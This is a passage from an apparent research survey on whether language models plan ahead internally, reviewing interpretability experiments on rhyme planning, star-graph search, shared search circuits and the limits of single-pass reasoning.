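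Jacopin's experiments on four small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, support this explanation. Injecting a rhyme word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Jacopin then replaced all the activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Edits had their main effect just before the rhyme word, which is where a model would choose the word if it were improvising.

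Jacopin thinks this limits where the Anthropic result applies but doesn't refute it, because the models are much smaller and the tools less detailed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also supports a difference by size. Its probes could predict the rhyme from the line break in larger models, and across Qwen, Gemma and Llama models this information appeared as size increased. Larger models therefore seem to plan a rhyme at the line break sometimes, and small ones rarely, if at all.

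### One search process or many

Wentworth's general-purpose search would use the same mechanism for many goals. If a language model contained such a process, the parts that help it plan a rhyme should also help it find a proof or a route.

The limited evidence mostly suggests separate mechanisms. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that their models don't use one circuit for every planning task. Successful cases share a pattern in which features for a planned word activate other features that prepare for it, but choosing "an" and completing a couplet involve different parts. Models learn to plan for a task when it is common and simple enough to be worth the capacity, so their planning abilities develop piecemeal.

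Maar and colleagues call planning universal, meaning that it appears across models. They used the same method to edit both rhymes and answers to questions, but this doesn't show that the models use the same circuit for both tasks.

Researchers can also miss a mechanism because their tools aren't suited to it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an attempt to find planning in code and cooking with the method that had worked for rhyme. The method failed because it needs distinct features for each group of possible outcomes. Rhymes have such features, probably because poems and nursery rhymes are so common in training data, but types in code and kinds of food don't. The models might still plan in those areas in a form the method can't detect. Rhyme may therefore be an unusually easy case to study and a poor basis for estimating how widely models plan.

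Small networks provide some evidence of transfer, but only between closely related problems. Frydenlund's networks could solve star graphs after training on certain trees, and Tong and colleagues' network applied what it learned about shortest paths on one map to others. These results suggest some generality within path-finding, but none shows that learning to search a graph helps with Sokoban, or that learning to plan a rhyme helps with a proof.

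*AlgoTrace* (2025) looks more broadly for basic operations that recur when language models solve route planning, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and graph navigation. Shared operations would be informative, but two tasks can both involve comparing options without sharing a search process, since almost any program compares numbers.

A more direct experiment would train a language model to find the first step in star graphs, then test it on branching proofs with invented words and on arithmetic puzzles like Countdown. If it improved on all of them, researchers could disable the attention heads it needs for star graphs. If the tasks share a search process, performance should then drop on all of them, while simpler skills, such as recalling facts, should survive. If performance dropped only on star graphs, the other improvements would have to come from something other than those heads.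 There is too little evidence on shared circuits to say which result is more likely.

### Whether shallow planning rules out hidden search

Xu and colleagues take their results as evidence that models have to write down complex plans, since even GPT-5.4 managed only seven steps on star graphs. They add that other researchers have found similar limits when models have to combine facts internally, so the limit may extend beyond planning. Hanna and Ameisen also found little complex planning in Qwen-3. They argue that backward planning is hard to learn because each task needs its own way of preparing for the planned word. They also argue that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" even when the model has wrongly predicted "a".

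Maar and colleagues mention a more sweeping argument by Kambhampati and co-authors that a system that spends constant time on each token can't do principled reasoning on its own. This goes too far, because a fixed amount of computation limits the size of the problem a network can solve but doesn't prevent it from searching within that limit. For example, Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network searched 20 steps ahead in one pass.

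There are good reasons not to generalize far from the negative results. They go out of date quickly, as the 2024 failures on star graphs did once researchers changed the training data. The smallest models don't plan rhymes, but Claude 3.5 Haiku does, so a failure at one size is poor evidence about a model a hundred times larger. The models whose internals researchers have examined are also much less capable than the strongest models of 2026. And a model may look further ahead in a domain it has trained on heavily, as Leela does in chess, than on an unfamiliar puzzle.

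A model may also spread its planning over many passes. When Claude chooses a rhyme, for example, the pass at the line break prepares information that later passes use. This lets a model do more work in total, but any chain of steps longer than the number of layers still has to go through the written words.

Changes in how a model is trained could matter more than its size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own bad choices. The Sokoban network, whose internal plan is the best understood of any network described so far, was trained with reinforcement learning. However, Xu and colleagues point out that language models trained this way can usually write out their reasoning, which gives them an easier way to solve the same problems. To test Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion, researchers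 could train a model with rewards for good couplets, without letting it write out its reasoning, and then repeat the tests for backward planning.
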